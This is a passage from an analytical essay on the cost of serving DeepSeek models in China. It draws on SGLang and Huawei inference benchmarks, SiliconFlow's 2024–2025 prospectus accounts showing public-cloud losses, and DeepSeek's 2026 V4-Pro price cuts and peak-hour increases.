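By May 2025 there was good evidence for Yuan's view that engineering could greatly lower the cost of serving DeepSeek's models. The team behind SGLang ran one of the models on 12 machines with eight H100s each. Like DeepSeek, the team used expert parallelism and separate machines for prefill and decoding. With inputs of 2,000 tokens, a prefill machine processed about 52,300 tokens a second and a decoding machine generated about 22,300. DeepSeek had reported 14,800 for decoding, but it was handling longer texts and using H800s,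 which have slower connections.

The SGLang team put its cost at 0.20 dollars per million output tokens, counting only the decoding machines at 2 dollars per GPU-hour. If customers sent 3.6 input tokens for every output token, as DeepSeek's did, prefill would add about 0.31 dollars. The total would be roughly 3.7 yuan per million output tokens, close to the 3.8 yuan implied by DeepSeek's figures and far below You's 150.

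This test came two months after Luchen closed its service. It used fully loaded machines, so it does not measure how many customers a host could find, but it does show that DeepSeek's throughput did not depend on secrets that other companies could not reproduce.

The same test puts Yuan's "dozens of times" in context. On the same hardware, the SGLang team's system generated up to five times as many tokens as a more common arrangement in which the GPUs share the arithmetic inside each layer. A gain of dozens of times requires a lower starting point, such as the roughly 350 tokens a second that the blogger's eight-H20 machine produced that spring, so it can reflect a poor original system as much as an excellent new one.

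Results on Huawei hardware are more relevant to Luchen. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Zuo and colleagues, who included researchers from Huawei and SiliconFlow, described running R1 on a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips joined by a fast network. Hu takes this as evidence that SiliconFlow was doing more than reselling access to the model. When each user received about 20 tokens a second, each chip generated 1,943 tokens a second in decoding. Eight chips would therefore generate about 15,500 tokens a second, slightly more than one of DeepSeek's H800 machines.

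Luchen had used the older 910B, and the paper appeared in June, three months after Luchen gave up. You was therefore right to say in early February that good software could get much more out of Chinese chips. It is less likely that his own company could have done this within a month on the hardware it had.

### The cost of faster text

Zuo and colleagues also measured the effect of promising users faster text. At about 67 tokens a second per user, each chip's output fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens a second.

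That difference can determine whether the host makes money. Suppose it rents each chip for 19.5 yuan an hour, the rate You assumed for an H800, and charges 8 yuan per million output tokens, DeepSeek's standard price for V3. At the slower speed, a chip brings in about 56 yuan an hour and makes a profit. At the faster speed, it brings in 15.5 yuan and loses money even before the host pays for prefill. At R1's price of 16 yuan, both speeds would cover the rent for decoding, so a host can more easily offer fast text when prices are high.

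The effect can be larger on a small system. In the February 2026 runs from SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark, an H100 produced 74.2 tokens a second when each user received 50 tokens a second. At 2 dollars an hour, a million tokens would cost about 7.50 dollars, or 54 yuan. The SGLang team had decoded the same number for 0.20 dollars on the same type of chip. The two systems also differ in size and software, so the speed promised to each user explains only part of the gap. A host in 2026 could easily lose money on R1 if it chose the wrong setup for the price it charged.

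### SiliconFlow's accounts

SiliconFlow disclosed its accounts when it applied on 30 June 2026 to list its shares in Hong Kong. Unlike benchmarks, which measure machines under chosen conditions, a host's accounts also reflect idle hours, discounts and free trials. The table uses figures from the company's *Application Proof*, a draft prospectus.

| Business and year | Revenue (million yuan) | Direct cost (million yuan) | Gross margin |
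|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud, 2024 | 1.1 | 4.0 | −271.6% |
| Public cloud, 2025 | 29.3 | 64.1 | −119.0% |
| On-premise, 2024 | 6.3 | 0.5 | 92.4% |
| On-premise, 2025 | 26.1 | 4.6 | 82.5% |
| Whole company, 2024 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 39.4% |
| Whole company, 2025 | 55.3 | 68.6 | −24.0% |

The widely reported public-cloud margin of −119% is correct. SiliconFlow spent 2.19 yuan on this business for every yuan it brought in. The company also has an on-premise business, which installs software on customers' own machines, so SiliconFlow doesn't have to rent them. The on-premise business's profit covered more than half of the public cloud's loss.

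SiliconFlow attributes the fall in its overall margin from 2024, to −24%, mainly to a change in what it sold. The public cloud, which lost money in both years, grew from 15% of revenue to 53%, although the public cloud's own margin improved. KrASIA presents the −24% as a reflection of the price war in AI inference. Low prices surely hurt, but they don't explain why the overall margin fell so far.

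These accounts are strong evidence that a leading independent host was selling below cost, but much weaker evidence about the cost of any particular token. About half of the public-cloud revenue, 15 million yuan, came from dedicated instances, machines reserved for one customer and sometimes rented for a fixed fee. Another 14.3 million came from the shared service, which charges by the token. SiliconFlow doesn't divide the costs between the two, and the platform has supported more than 170 models, many of them much smaller than R1. China AI Dispatch's *The Toll Booth* goes too far when it claims in its subtitle that the company loses money on every token, because SiliconFlow could lose money on average while making a profit on some models and a heavy loss on others.

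SiliconFlow's vouchers for free tokens further complicate the margin. When a paying customer uses one, SiliconFlow counts the computing cost as a direct cost of the business, which makes paid tokens look more expensive to serve than they are. It counts the cost as marketing if the user has never paid. Users who had never paid used 54.2 million yuan of computing power in 2025, nearly twice the public cloud's revenue. With this included, the public cloud cost about four yuan for every yuan it earned.

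SiliconFlow's volume can be roughly compared with that of You's hypothetical company. SiliconFlow says it supplied 1.5% of China's tokens in 2025, and its market forecast implies a national total of about 2.4 quadrillion that year. Its own volume was therefore around 36 trillion tokens, or 100 billion a day, which fits the daily averages it gives for December 2024 (47.8 billion) and December 2025 (163.1 billion). You's company also handled 100 billion tokens a day, although he counted only output and SiliconFlow counts input as well.

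SiliconFlow's computing costs in 2025, including the free tokens it booked as marketing, were about 114 million yuan, or 9.5 million a month. You's company would have spent 450 million a month. If 22% of SiliconFlow's tokens were output, as at DeepSeek, You's cost of 150 yuan per million would still come to about 97 million a month, ten times what SiliconFlow paid. Smaller models account for some of that gap, and the 22% is a guess. But SiliconFlow, with roughly this volume, was losing money at a far lower cost per token than You had assumed.

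The accounts fit Yang You's argument about spare capacity better. SiliconFlow blames the public cloud's losses largely on renting enough computing power to keep the service available while its user base was growing. It also admits that use of the rented machines was still "gradually ramping up". How much reserve it kept is unknown. In April 2026 it handled 1.07 trillion tokens on its busiest day, 1.85 times the month's daily average of 578.5 billion. Demand can vary more than that within a day, but the daily totals alone imply a need for far less than the fivefold reserve he had called for.

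Yang You's claim that more users bring larger losses was partly true of SiliconFlow. The gross loss on its public cloud rose 12-fold, from 2.9 million yuan in 2024 to 34.8 million in 2025. But revenue rose 27-fold, so the loss on each yuan of sales fell from 2.72 yuan to 1.19. SiliconFlow credits the improvement to faster inference, busier machines and spreading its rent over more revenue. An investor willing to fund a few more years of growth could reasonably see this as progress, while a company of Luchen's size might see only the larger total loss.

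Yuan's emphasis on engineering also looks incomplete. SiliconFlow made its large throughput gain in April 2025, but its public cloud still lost money over the year. Better software lets a host use fewer machines, but it cannot create demand for machines rented too early or make customers pay for tokens they are used to getting free. Hu concludes that SiliconFlow may best protect its margins by putting its software inside customers' own computing systems instead of selling interchangeable API calls. The 82.5% on-premise margin supports that advice and makes You's low opinion of the token business easier to understand.

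Investors still kept paying for growth. SiliconFlow raised money three times in the first half of 2026, and the last round valued it at 7.74 billion yuan, according to KrASIA. Its listing was still at an early stage on 30 October, when the website of China's securities regulator showed the company's application as "received", with materials dated 19 October, according to 东方财富网's *硅基流动赴港IPO备案申请状态显示为“已接收”* (2026).

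### DeepSeek's price changes in 2026

SiliconFlow's losses date from a period when prices were very low, in large part because of DeepSeek. In 2026 DeepSeek cut its prices further, then raised them sharply. The table shows the prices TMTPost reported for V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that DeepSeek released in preview in April.

| V4-Pro price, yuan per million tokens | Cached input | Other input | Output |
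|---|---|---|---|
| List price before the permanent cut | 0.1 | 12 | 24 |
| Permanent price announced in May | 0.025 | 3 | 6 |
| Off-peak price from 17 August | 0.15 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Peak price from 17 August | 0.3 | 9 | 27 |

The permanent cut made less difference than it seems to, because customers had been getting the same 75% discount as a temporary offer since late April. The August increase made output 4.5 times as expensive during peak hours, which run from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time. The off-peak price of output also more than doubled. Around the start of July, China AI Dispatch had reported an advance notice from DeepSeek that peak prices would double, and had expected off-peak prices to stay the same.

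DeepSeek said it wanted to allocate resources more sensibly and encourage customers to move work to other times of day. A shortage of computing power is a likely reason. TMTPost reported that early in August the smaller V4-Flash model was so popular that some users could barely reach DeepSeek's official API. Higher daytime prices move some work to hours when machines would otherwise be idle, which reduces the spare capacity a host needs. You had accused DeepSeek in March 2025 of ignoring the cost of that spare capacity.

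The price changes don't show what V4-Pro costs to run. DeepSeek may have sold it at a loss in June to win customers, or it may have made a profit at 6 yuan and charged more in August because demand exceeded supply. The cost of generating a token is very unlikely to have fallen by three quarters and then risen above its starting point within four months, as the price did.

Other Chinese developers were raising prices too. TMTPost reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that the average Chinese API price for output rose from 12.2 yuan per million tokens in the first quarter of 2025 to 21.9 yuan in the second quarter of 2026. Such increases let independent hosts charge more, provided that their rents don't rise as quickly. SiliconFlow (2026) announced in August that it would introduce its own time-based pricing for V4-Flash on 1 September.
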